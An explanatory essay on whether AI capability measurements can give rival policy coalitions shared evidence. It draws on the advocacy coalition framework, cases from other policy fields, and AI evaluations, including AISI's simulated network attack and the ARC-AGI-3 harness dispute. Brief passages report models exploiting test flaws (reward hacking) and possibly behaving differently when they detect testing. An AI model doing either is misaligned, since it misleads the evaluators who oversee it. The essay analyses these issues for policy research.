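# Can measurement give rival AI policy coalitions shared evidence about risk?

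## Rival coalitions in AI policy and the idea of analytical tractability

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) take advice from people who disagree about what its main dangers are. Some fear that future systems could cause a catastrophe. Others want governments to deal first with discrimination, fraud and surveillance by systems already in use. Still others expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, or believe that restricting it would do society more harm than good. All of them can draw on a growing body of measurements. Researchers test what AI models can do, track how fast the models improve, run trials of how much they help people and record accidents.

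The advocacy coalition framework, a theory from political science, addresses whether such measurements can give these groups any common ground. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created it in the 1980s, partly because they thought existing theories of policymaking neglected scientific and technical information. They expected opponents to learn from each other more readily where both sides accept the same quantitative data and the same theory for interpreting them. Analytical tractability is the extent to which data and theory that both sides accept can answer a question.

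### Coalitions, beliefs and learning

Weible and Nohrstedt's *The advocacy coalition framework* summarises the theory of the same name, which studies policy subsystems. A policy subsystem is everyone who tries to influence policy on one topic in one territory, including officials, companies, campaigners, scientists and journalists. People and organisations in a subsystem form an advocacy coalition only if they share basic policy beliefs and coordinate to turn them into policy. The coordination can be weak, such as passing on information, or strong, such as drawing up and carrying out a joint plan. Subsystems regularly contain between one and five coalitions, and a rivalry can last for decades.

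Beliefs come in three layers. Deep core beliefs are general values that a person brings to every issue. Policy core beliefs are a coalition's basic commitments on a particular issue, and they rarely change. Secondary beliefs are narrower views on facts and policy tools, and they change more easily. Someone might believe that governments should be able to stop the release of a dangerous AI model (a policy core belief) and that the computing power used to train a model is the best trigger for an inspection (a secondary belief). Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected people to give up secondary beliefs before admitting any weakness in the policy core. Evidence against the computing-power trigger should therefore meet less resistance than evidence that no model is dangerous enough to stop.

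The resistance has a psychological source. Nobody can process all the information that bears on a policy, so people use their existing beliefs to decide what deserves attention and what it means. They accept welcome findings easily but question the method and funding behind unwelcome ones. In open conflict, people also tend to exaggerate their opponents' power and malice, which Sabatier and his colleagues called the "devil shift". They may then treat a rival's statistics as a manoeuvre and never consider whether the statistics are correct.

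In this theory, learning is a lasting change in what people think or intend to do that results from experience and bears on their policy beliefs. It includes greater skill in debate as well as a better grasp of cause and effect, so a coalition that studies its opponents' data only to rebut them has learned something. Shared evidence requires a narrower kind, cross-coalition learning, in which one coalition lastingly changes its beliefs because of experience or information that its rivals also use.

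### The tractability hypothesis and its companion

Weible and Nohrstedt hypothesise that problems with "accepted quantitative data and theory" are "more conducive to policy-oriented learning across belief systems" than problems whose data and theory are "generally qualitative, quite subjective, or altogether lacking". This is one of five hypotheses they list about learning. Others concern the level of conflict, the professional forums where rivals meet and the brokers who mediate between them. They credit the idea to Jenkins-Smith's 1990 book *Democratic Politics and Policy Analysis*. Jenkins-Smith had already studied policy analysts inside the US federal government. In 1988 he used cases from energy policy to describe how analysis both prompts policy change and reacts to it, and how the organisation that employs the analyst constrains the work.

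The word "accepted" matters because a precise number that only one side trusts leaves a problem as intractable as before. Intractability in this sense means uncertainty combined with disagreement over the quality of the data or theories. The hypothesis requires theory as well as data, since two coalitions can agree on every figure and still differ over what the figures imply. Under the hypothesis, good data should make learning between coalitions more common, but it does not guarantee learning in any given dispute.

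Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also expected more learning across coalitions on problems that involve natural systems than on purely social or political ones. They reasoned that controlled experiments are easier to carry out on natural systems, and that many of the critical variables in these systems are "not themselves active strategists." A river's course, for example, does not depend on what hydrologists predict.

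AI fits neither side of this division well. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times under controlled conditions, which they can't do with a legislature or a labour market. But the harm a model does outside the laboratory depends on companies, criminals, users and regulators, who all adjust their behaviour to one another and to what is being measured. A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may also behave differently when tested. If the hypothesis is right, rival coalitions would be most likely to learn from each other on narrow questions about what a given model can do in a given setting, and least likely to do so on questions about what society will do with it.

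### Whether tractability belongs to the problem or to the experts

Jenkins-Smith treated tractability as an attribute of the problem. Weible (2008), in *Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems*, treated it as an attribute of the people who study the problem and renamed it "analytic compatibility", the extent to which the experts active in a subsystem share theories and methods. He reasoned that whether a phenomenon counts as complex or tractable depends mainly on the state of existing theory and method, and less on the phenomenon itself. Experts with a similar approach study the same parts of a system, measure them in the same way and make similar arguments about cause and effect.

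Weible proposed measuring compatibility by matching experts' academic disciplines, but warned against relying on this measure too heavily, since discipline should explain only part of how experts behave. The measure is awkward to apply to AI because computer scientists take several positions on catastrophic risk despite their shared training.

If Weible is right, better measurement helps resolve a stubborn disagreement about AI only if experts on both sides accept the method behind it. The older view recommends better measurement, such as a harder test, a larger trial or a longer record of incidents, without that condition. On Weible's view, the same question may be tractable among engineers who evaluate models but intractable between those engineers and the lawyers or sociologists who study discrimination. Tractability could also rise while the technology stays the same, if rival experts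 designed a study together, and it could fall if a new discipline joined the argument.

One difficulty with the revision is that compatibility may result from low political conflict as much as it causes learning. Weible distinguished three types of subsystem. A unitary subsystem has a single dominant coalition, and its experts mostly agree. In a collaborative subsystem, rival coalitions cooperate, and experts reconcile their differences through joint fact-finding. In an adversarial subsystem, experts disagree on theory, data and methods, and become central allies of their own coalitions. Coalitions listen more readily to experts whose approach reinforces what they already believe, so in a conflict they select experts as well as evidence to fit their beliefs. A researcher who finds both expert agreement and learning between coalitions would have to show that low conflict did not cause both.

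*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how far participants in AI policy draw on common sources. The study used language models to extract citations from 2,664 substantive comments on 40 US federal dockets, the public files in which agencies collect responses to a proposed rule or a request for information, and then classified each source. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than comments of equal length from other groups, while governments, universities and civil society organisations supplied more research and legal sources. The cited research was split almost evenly between peer-reviewed articles and preprints, which are papers released before journal review. Peer review can therefore hardly serve as an agreed test of which AI data count as evidence.

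Tran and colleagues sorted commenters by type of organisation, and a university or a company can belong to any coalition, so their results do not show whether rivals read the same studies. They also report a more relevant earlier finding by Furnas and colleagues. Of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks on the two sides of US party politics, only 5% were cited by both sides. That finding concerns party politics rather than AI policy coalitions, and a person can accept a paper without citing it. Still, where the two sides' reading overlaps so little, they may never argue over data, because each side is looking at different data.

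Dunlop and Radaelli, in *Systematizing Policy Learning*, use tractability for another purpose. They reviewed the scattered research on how policymakers learn and sorted it along two dimensions, which together give four kinds of learning. The first is problem tractability, by which they mean a low level of uncertainty. The second is actor certification, meaning whether the participants recognise a person or institution as a legitimate teacher.

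| | No recognised teacher | A recognised teacher or institution |
|---|---|---|
| **Low tractability** | Reflexive learning: people deliberate on equal terms, and their preferences can change | Epistemic learning: experts inform policymakers who face high uncertainty |
| **High tractability** | Bargaining: people with fixed preferences learn as a by-product of negotiation | Learning in the shadow of hierarchy: rules and institutions direct what people learn |

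In this scheme, tractability determines what kind of learning occurs but not how much. The scheme also conflicts with the older hypothesis. Dunlop and Radaelli place advocacy coalition research on learning between rivals under reflexive learning, which requires high uncertainty, whereas Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected such learning to become more likely as accepted data and theory accumulate. Some of this conflict is verbal, because Dunlop and Radaelli are concerned with how well people can calculate the consequences of a decision, and Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith with whether opponents trust the same analysis. The rest is substantive, because people who can all work out what they stand to gain or lose may simply negotiate. For example, an accepted count of AI accidents could help two coalitions agree on a useful reporting rule without either learning from the other or changing its mind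 about how dangerous AI is. Dunlop and Radaelli built their scheme from a literature review and did not test it against cases, so it does not show how often this happens.

### Four coalitions in AI policy

At least one published study has applied the framework to AI. In *The Dynamics of AI Policymaking in the US*, a conference paper on the Biden administration, Müller-Perron (2025) identified two coalitions: the "innovation regulationists", who favoured minimal regulation, and the "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter controls. Müller-Perron attributes the scarcity of binding American rules largely to the first coalition's influence. This two-way division suits a study of why Congress and the agencies regulated so little, but it is too coarse for a study of evidence, because people can want stricter controls for quite different reasons and find different facts persuasive.

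In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) analysed manifesto-style texts and found three groups: proponents of existential risk, who stress catastrophic scenarios; accelerationists, who want to unleash AI as a transformative force; and critical scholars, who stress present harms rooted in inequality. Adding those who view AI as a normal technology makes four.

The catastrophic-risk coalition, which includes groups such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, gives priority to preventing very large harm from advanced AI. Since the harm they fear has not happened, members of the coalition have to rely on indirect evidence. They use capability evaluations, which are controlled tests of what a model can do, often of dangerous abilities, and they measure how fast such abilities are growing.

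The present-harms coalition gives priority to harms that deployed systems already cause. The advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch is typical. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) ask policymakers to concentrate on accountability and criticise notions such as superintelligence as analytically weak. On this view, the most telling evidence is a documented case with identifiable victims, such as the Dutch scandal over discriminatory algorithms in the administration of childcare policy, or an audit that measures how a system treats different groups.

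The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known proponents of the normal-technology view, which holds that AI will change society gradually, as earlier general technologies did. Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* associates the view with a practical agenda: a wider consumer-protection mandate for the US Federal Trade Commission, audits of hiring software for bias, and antitrust enforcement. Much of this would suit the present-harms coalition too. The view's distinctive claim is about pace, so a high test score counts for less until people use the ability it measures. The most important evidence is how quickly companies and public bodies adopt AI and how well institutions adapt.

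Members of the acceleration coalition hold that the benefits of fast AI development outweigh the reasons to restrict it. They give heavy weight to gains in productivity, science and medicine, and to the harm done by delay and by regulation in other industries. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published a manifesto for technological optimism in 2023, is a representative member.

These pairings of coalition and evidence are inferred from what each group believes, and the overall grouping is provisional. Oldenburg and Papyshev's texts are evidence of shared belief but not of coordination, which the framework also requires. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith recommended following a subsystem for ten years or more, and several of these alignments are younger than that. Not all countries divide this way, either. Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy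 problem*, mapped 6,421 statements about AI by German parties, interest groups, experts and officials. Most speakers treated AI as a matter of innovation policy, and the debate was highly fragmented. The statements date from the term of a government that left office in December 2021, before chatbots made AI a subject of everyday argument, so German opinion may have divided into clearer camps since.

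Some writers have sought common ground between the coalitions. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) described the division between near-term and long-term concerns as fuzzy and probably overstated. Maas worked at the Cambridge centre, while Stix had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI. They urged the two communities to adopt what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measure and set aside their reasons for it. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more political argument that whichever harm a reader fears, its source is the power of the same few AI companies. Loi and colleagues state that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, so it disagrees with the catastrophic-risk coalition more about emphasis and reasoning than about whether such risks deserve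 any attention.

### Three questions to ask of a measurement

For any piece of evidence in such a dispute, the tractability hypothesis raises the questions of whether the rivals accept the measurement and whether they accept the theory used to interpret it. The layered account of belief suggests a third question that the hypothesis omits, which is whether the measurement bears on a belief the rivals actually dispute.

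Suppose a town is arguing about whether to lower the speed limit on the road past its school. Parents want the lower limit and a drivers' association opposes it. The council installs a radar counter, which records a typical speed of 34 miles per hour. The association might object that the counter stands at the foot of a hill, where everyone drives faster. The rivals would then disagree about the measurement, and the council could move the counter or add a second one.

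Now suppose that both sides trust the figure. The parents infer that children are in danger, because a faster car injures a pedestrian more severely. The association answers that accidents on this road happen at a badly designed junction and would happen at any speed. The two sides disagree about what speed implies for safety, so a study of past accidents might help, but more radar readings will not.

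Finally, suppose the association also accepts the parents' reasoning. Its members object because they believe that the council wants a lower limit to collect more fines, and that nobody should give it another way to raise money. They can accept both the figure and the theory and still oppose the change just as strongly, because neither is relevant to their objection.

AI disputes can stall at each of these points. Stix and Maas give an example in which people disagree about theory. Researchers have observed present-day systems failing in ways their designers did not intend. Some scholars regard these failures as small-scale versions of the trouble that far more capable systems would cause, while others consider the extrapolation unwarranted, even though both groups can fully accept the same experimental results.

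Whether a measurement bears on a disputed belief depends on which coalitions are arguing. The catastrophic-risk coalition and holders of the normal-technology view disagree about how soon AI will transform society, so a reliable finding that AI abilities are growing quickly is relevant to their dispute. Holders of the normal-technology view may still answer that ability is a poor guide to adoption. The finding is much less relevant when the catastrophic-risk coalition is arguing with someone who agrees that AI is improving fast but thinks regulators should first help people already harmed by algorithms.

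## What happened in other policy fields when the data were good

Disputes over energy, fish farming, water and climate give the tractability hypothesis only limited support. Participants in American fish-farming partnerships learned more where the science was uncertain. In climate negotiations, growing certainty may have changed what governments argue about without reducing how much they argue.

### Energy disputes of the 1970s and 1980s

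Jenkins-Smith developed his ideas about analysis and learning from US federal energy policy, including a dispute over Alaskan oil. The 1973 law that cleared the way for a pipeline across the state also banned exports of the oil. Supporters of the ban wanted to protect the country's energy supply. The ban also benefited American shipping companies, because an older law reserves cargo between US ports for US-flag vessels. Economists could estimate what the ban cost, and Jenkins-Smith co-wrote an analysis of its economic effects. But even an estimate everyone accepted could not show whether a more secure supply was worth the price, or whether shipping companies deserved the business.

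A similar argument arose over natural gas in 1983, when Congress was considering whether to lift price controls on "old gas" from established fields. Shell published a study of the costs and benefits of the additional gas to the US economy. Staff of a House subcommittee calculated what producing an extra 52 trillion cubic feet would cost consumers. The Consumer Federation of America and a group of independent gas producers then issued a joint analysis of Shell's study. Lifting the controls could benefit the economy as a whole and still raise household bills, so Shell and the House staff could both have been right. Better geological data would have improved both calculations, but the two sides would still have had to decide whether the economy or the consumer mattered more.

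These cases help explain where the hypothesis came from, but a theory drawn from one set of cases needs different cases to test it.

### Learning where the science is uncertain

Fish and shellfish farming is controversial along American coasts. Supporters point out that the United States imports most of its seafood. Critics object to pollution from the pens, the spread of disease and the escape of farmed fish. In several states, officials, farmers, scientists and sometimes environmentalists meet in partnerships to discuss research and regulation.

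Leach, Weible and colleagues (2014), in *Fostering Learning through Collaboration*, surveyed 121 participants in 10 of these partnerships. They measured two kinds of learning, gaining knowledge and changing beliefs, and found that between 56% and 87% of participants had learned something. People gained more knowledge where they thought the procedures were fair and the other participants trustworthy. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, they also gained more knowledge when the available science was uncertain. Participants with less technical competence gained more knowledge too. A simple explanation for both results is that these people had more left to learn.

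*Learning and Belief Change in a Collaborative Policy Subsystem* (Vince 2010), a master's thesis by one of the co-authors, had already found a similar pattern in nine partnerships from the same project. Members rated, on a four-point scale, how serious a problem the lack of good science was for deciding where to put fish farms and how to run them. Each step towards "very serious" was associated with a score 0.15 points higher on a learning scale from −2 to +2, and with about 50% higher odds of having changed a professional opinion. Of 110 respondents, 61 had changed their opinion on at least one scientific or policy issue, at least partly because of the partnership. Vince suggested that poor science leaves room for learning because members can clear it up together.

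The evidence is weaker than these figures make it look. The question recorded each member's opinion of the science, which may differ from its actual state. Members who learned a lot about fish farming may have noticed gaps in the science that others missed, and so come to think less of it because of what they learned. Vince tried using each partnership's average opinion instead, but nine partnerships were too few for a reliable model.

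One partnership also fits the pattern badly. A Washington State committee on shellfish farming dealt with the geoduck, a large burrowing clam. Vince judged that there was very little accepted science on the geoduck, and the committee's members reported less general learning than those of any other partnership. They also rated their meetings lowest for trust and effective facilitation, so hostility could explain the result as easily as the state of the science.

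Vince's survey questions also did not establish whether rivals had learned from each other. They covered whether members understood other people's perspectives better, but someone can understand an opponent's view and still reject it.

Science can also be uncertain without being disputed. If everyone in a partnership accepts that nobody has measured a farm's effect on the seabed, they can commission the missing study together. The hypothesis predicts less learning both where data are missing and where rivals reject each other's data. The aquaculture results count mainly against the prediction about missing data.

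A Dutch case gives the hypothesis more support. Vince cites Sander Meijerink's research on coastal flood policy, which found that debates in the late 1960s and early 1970s were largely intractable, partly because the participants had little shared knowledge of coastal ecology. However, this is a single dispute, and the lack of shared knowledge was only one of its difficulties.

Rival coalitions can get along better without making more use of science. In 2009 Weible and Sabatier compared adversarial and collaborative periods in water-quality policy in the Lake Tahoe basin. Some of the rival coalitions' beliefs had converged in the collaborative period, but participants relied no more on science-based beliefs to explain their support for policy proposals than they had in the adversarial period. Weible and Sabatier cautioned that some of the change in beliefs might reflect new people replacing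 earlier participants, rather than anyone changing their mind.

### Climate science and the argument over who should pay

In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that summarises climate research, was uncertain whether humans were responsible for warming. By 2021 it called the human influence "unequivocal". Scientists write the panel's reports, but governments negotiate each Summary for Policymakers line by line and must all approve it. The negotiations therefore provide a record of which findings governments dispute, and with whom.

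Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, used this record to examine whether governments argue less about more certain findings. He collected 574 statements from six summaries that governments negotiated in 2013–14 and 2021–23. A newsletter that covers the sessions reports which countries asked to change a draft statement and which defended its wording. For each statement, Hai scored each pair of countries 100 if they took the same side, −100 if they took opposite sides and 0 if they did not interact.

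Hai also estimated an ideal-point model, which infers political positions from behaviour. Political scientists often apply such models to votes, placing people who usually vote together close to each other on a line. In Hai's version, a country that asks for changes to a draft is probably far from it, one that defends the draft is close to it, and a silent one is somewhere in between. Hai acknowledges that silence may reflect a small delegation more than a moderate opinion.

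Large emitters appeared at both ends of the line, with older industrial powers such as the United States at one end and emerging economies such as India at the other. If the main argument were between countries that cause climate change and countries that suffer from it, large emitters should all be at one end and vulnerable countries at the other. Countries' positions on the US-led international order, estimated from their record at the UN General Assembly, explained 48% of the variation in where they fell on the line. Their total emissions explained 13%. Hai interprets this as a conflict over how to share the burden of cutting emissions.

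He then examined whether uncertainty affected the conflict, using the confidence levels that the panel attaches to its findings. Countries with opposed political positions disagreed less about uncertain statements than about certain ones. Hai attributes this to large emitters' common interest in doubt. China and the United States may disagree about which of them should cut emissions, but both can support wording that weakens the case for cuts by anyone. When a finding is too certain to weaken, they can no longer compromise in this way, and they argue instead over whether the text should emphasise the historical emissions of rich countries or the rapid growth of emissions elsewhere.

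The effect is small, and Hai calls this part of the evidence "only suggestive". For the most politically divided countries, moving from the most certain to the most uncertain statements raised the agreement score by 0.37 points, with a wide margin of error. For the United States and Saudi Arabia, which agreed on 14 statements and disagreed on 22, a change of that size would mean about two fewer disagreements. (Hai describes the key coefficient as negative in the text, but it is positive in his table, as it must be for his argument to hold.) He had also predicted that uncertainty would increase conflict between large and small emitters, but he detected no such effect.

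It is also hard to tell from how diplomats negotiate whether they have learned anything. A delegation may privately accept a finding and still oppose the wording that describes it. Governments also bargain over how much uncertainty to express, so the confidence levels may reflect politics.

Even with these limits, Hai's results suggest that when rivals accept a finding, its consequences become harder to avoid, and the rivals may argue more about who should bear them. The tractability hypothesis omits this possibility. Similarly, if every AI policy coalition accepted a test showing that some models were dangerous, the coalitions could still disagree about whether the resulting rules should apply to a few large companies or to everyone who develops such models.

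### Whether more research makes a controversy worse

In 2004 Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued that science can make environmental controversies worse. Different disciplines study different parts of a complicated problem, and each can produce sound findings, so people on each side can choose the facts that fit their values and interests. More research gives them more facts to choose from. Sarewitz thought apparent uncertainty was often a conflict between legitimate ways of understanding a problem, which more data may not resolve. He therefore wanted people to argue openly about their values before expecting science to help. Hai cites him for a related point, that each side can use uncertainty to argue for its position.

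The dispute over a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada fits this account. Vince, drawing on work by Connie Ozawa, explains that both sides appealed to sound science, the US Department of Energy to argue that the site was safe, and the state of Nevada and environmentalists to argue that it was not.

The best reply to Sarewitz is that opponents have less freedom to choose their facts if they plan the research together. In joint fact-finding, the parties agree on the questions, methods and experts before the study begins, so the losing side can't as easily object that the researchers asked the wrong question. Vince illustrates the problem with a case in Brooklyn, where the US Environmental Protection Agency planned a health assessment without considering that residents ate fish from the East River. Residents pointed out the omission at a public hearing. If they hadn't, they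 would have had a good reason to reject the results, however carefully the agency had measured everything else.

The aquaculture research also gives some reason for optimism. Leach and colleagues found that new knowledge made participants more likely to change their opinions, contrary to the idea that people mainly use information to reinforce what they already believe. But people who join a partnership may be more open to persuasion than those who stay away, so the result may not hold in a more hostile dispute.

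Climate science supports both Sarewitz and his critics. The panel's reports have made it much harder to deny that humans are warming the planet, which has narrowed the range of claims a government can plausibly make. Yet at the UN climate conference in December 2023, the presidency, held by the United Arab Emirates, claimed that there was "no science" behind demands to phase out fossil fuels to limit warming to 1.5 °C. Hai notes that the presidency could rely partly on the panel's latest report, which barely mentioned a phase-out. Countries that produce fossil fuels had successfully lobbied to remove the references from its summary. Governments that agreed on the cause of warming could still choose which evidence to use about how to limit it.

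### How thinly researchers have tested the hypothesis

Few studies isolate the effect of tractability. Weible and Nohrstedt cite a 2009 review of research using the advocacy coalition framework, which has five hypotheses about learning. Researchers had tested the tractability hypothesis less often than those about the level of conflict and professional forums, but more often than those about natural systems and policy brokers. The evidence on learning between coalitions was mixed. For example, Larsen and colleagues found in 2006 that rivals had learned from each other about secondary beliefs, as the theory predicts, but also about policy core beliefs, which it predicts will change little. Weible and Nohrstedt concluded that learning needed more attention than any other part of the framework.

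The effect of tractability on learning between rivals is difficult to test because the level of conflict may also affect it. Weible and Nohrstedt expect rivals to learn most from each other when conflict is moderate. When there is too little conflict, they attend to more pressing issues, and when there is too much, they concentrate on defending their positions. A fair test would therefore compare disputes that are about equally heated but differ in whether the rivals accept the same data and theory.

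Whether evidence persuades people also depends on the positions they already hold. Heikkila, Weible and Gerlak (2020), in *When does science persuade (or not persuade) in high‐conflict policy contexts?*, proposed a typology that accounts for both these positions and the characteristics of the scientific information. This improves on treating tractability as the only influence, since the same well-measured finding might persuade an undecided person and have no effect on a committed opponent.

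Researchers also disagree about what counts as learning. According to Vince, Bennett and Howlett complained in 1992 that vague and conflicting definitions made studies difficult to compare. Some researchers who use the framework have since described research on learning within it as stagnant, and others are still trying to establish a common vocabulary. Until they do, one study may count a participant's better understanding of the regulations as learning, while another counts only a change of belief.

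## Tests of what AI models can do

Capability evaluations are closer than most evidence about AI to the controlled experiments that Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith had in mind, and someone who doubts a score can often run a similar test. But every score depends on choices about tasks, tools and scoring, and coalitions that distrust each other can dispute any of these choices before they discuss what the score means.

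### How an evaluation is built

An evaluator starts with a claim to test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about the most a model can do from claims that one model outperforms another or that a company's safeguards withstand attack. To measure the most a model can do, evaluators should give it the best tools and the largest budget that a capable user would have. To compare two models, they should give both the same tools and budget, even if neither then performs at its best.

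Some tasks are exam questions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asks models questions in chemistry and biology and compares their scores with those of people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience. AISI reports that these experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, so a model can beat them and still get half the questions wrong.

Other evaluations give the model a task to do on a computer. A language model only produces text, so evaluators connect it to a harness, which is software that carries out the model's commands, returns the results and keeps a record of earlier steps. They also set a budget, usually in tokens. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. With a poor harness or a small budget, a model may fail at a task it could otherwise do.

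Some tests can be scored automatically. In the simplest hacking tests, evaluators hide text in a computer system and the model passes if it retrieves the text. But a model sometimes earns credit by exploiting a flaw in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI cites an evaluation of its model GPT-5.4 by METR, an American non-profit. The first results suggested that the model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR's reviewers read the runs and discounted the successes that came from reward hacking.

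The time a human expert needs to finish a task shows how hard it is. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on more than a third of its shorter hacking tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI has few timings for the longest tasks, which matter most for judging the best models.

The last step is to infer danger from the score. After a model scores high in hacking or biology, a company may decide that the public version should refuse certain requests. That decision requires a theory of what would happen outside the test, and evaluators doubt how good their theories are. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, warned that results may reveal little about any setting except the one tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation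 at Stanford University, told NPR that the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to groups of models that act on their own, because more things can affect the result.

### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI built a simulated corporate network to test whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack from start to finish. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete it. A later AISI post, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, puts the figure at 20 hours.

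The researchers first compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to up to 100 million tokens increased Opus 4.6's average to 16. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need for the whole task. Counting steps therefore makes a model look closer to success than it is.

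In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models by completion rate. A model that succeeded 45% of the time in the long run could easily score three in one set of ten and six in the next. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done this before, which makes it more likely that the newer version really was better. Performance was still rising at the 100-million-token limit, so the scores understate what the models could do if more money were spent on each attempt. A full attempt by the best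 model of early 2026 cost only about £65, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability.

The simulation was easier than a real attack. AISI gave the models access to the network at the outset, nobody was defending it, and it lacked common defensive software. Models were also not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

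Other evidence suggests that the missing alarms matter. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which said in March 2026 that AI models' attacks at the time tended to be fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested models on a separate set of simulated networks, some with defences. The models exploited real weaknesses in websites and sometimes got past defensive software. However, their results varied widely between runs, they struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in, and they left warning signs for defenders.

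### What the coalitions can accept in the result

Two technology journalists drew different lessons from the same AISI test, though neither disputed its figures. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* presented the test as a warning about the speed of AI development. Tom Quinn wrote that it was not yet clear whether the model posed the fundamental threat that Anthropic claimed.

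The policy coalitions could divide similarly. For the catastrophic-risk coalition, the important finding is that models went from completing fewer than two steps to completing the whole attack in under two years. People who hold the normal-technology view can accept this and answer that an undefended network is a poor guide to how models would fare against companies with security software and staff who respond to alarms. The two groups disagree about theory, and another experiment could help. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time response to its simulations. If models still completed the attack, the normal-technology answer would be much weaker. Repeated failure would weaken the case that models already threaten well-run organisations, although the catastrophic-risk coalition could reasonably ask to see the next model's results.

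Members of the acceleration coalition can also accept the figures because, as AISI points out too, the same skills help defenders find and repair weaknesses before criminals exploit them. A test of attack alone can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. The result is relevant to the present-harms coalition if criminals use such models to steal people's data or disable hospitals, but it has much less bearing on that coalition's complaint about discriminatory software.

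All four could support AISI's practical advice to install security updates promptly, restrict access and keep good logs. This would be an incompletely theorized agreement of the kind Stix and Maas recommended, but not cross-coalition learning, because nobody would have to change their mind about AI to support such advice.

### One model, two scores

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, where players must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. Scores depend on how many actions the model takes compared with people. On the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

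The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it has written. The higher score came from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories into summaries. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort under each harness. At the "none" level, Astra scored 96.7% under the harness with OpenAI's features, well above its best result under the standard harness.

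OpenAI had already criticised the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and summaries. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. OpenAI argued that a test should use the settings customers use. ARC Prize defends its approach by arguing that a common harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a truly general intelligence should manage without special help.

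Both scores are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. Comparing Astra with a rival model requires the standard harness, while estimating what a criminal could do with a model requires the most effective one, because a criminal would use it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, mixed them up by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. When both models used the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

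A high score on a reasoning test gives an AI company good publicity, but a high score on a hacking test may lead to restrictions or delay a release. Coalitions that distrust the companies therefore have reason to check that a company tests for dangerous abilities with settings as generous as those it wants for reasoning tests.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labeled, which settles most of the argument about measurement. However, the parties disagreed about method, not about how to regulate AI. It is still unclear what a nearly perfect score means. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Many problems outside the test lack the fixed rules and definite goals that the games have.

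### Faulty tasks

Tests can also have more ordinary flaws. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability, tests whether models can fix faults in real software by running automatic checks on each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct fixes. Those 138 problems made up 27.6% of the test, so at least 16% of the whole test was defective. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

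FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, had similar flaws. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created it, issued a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

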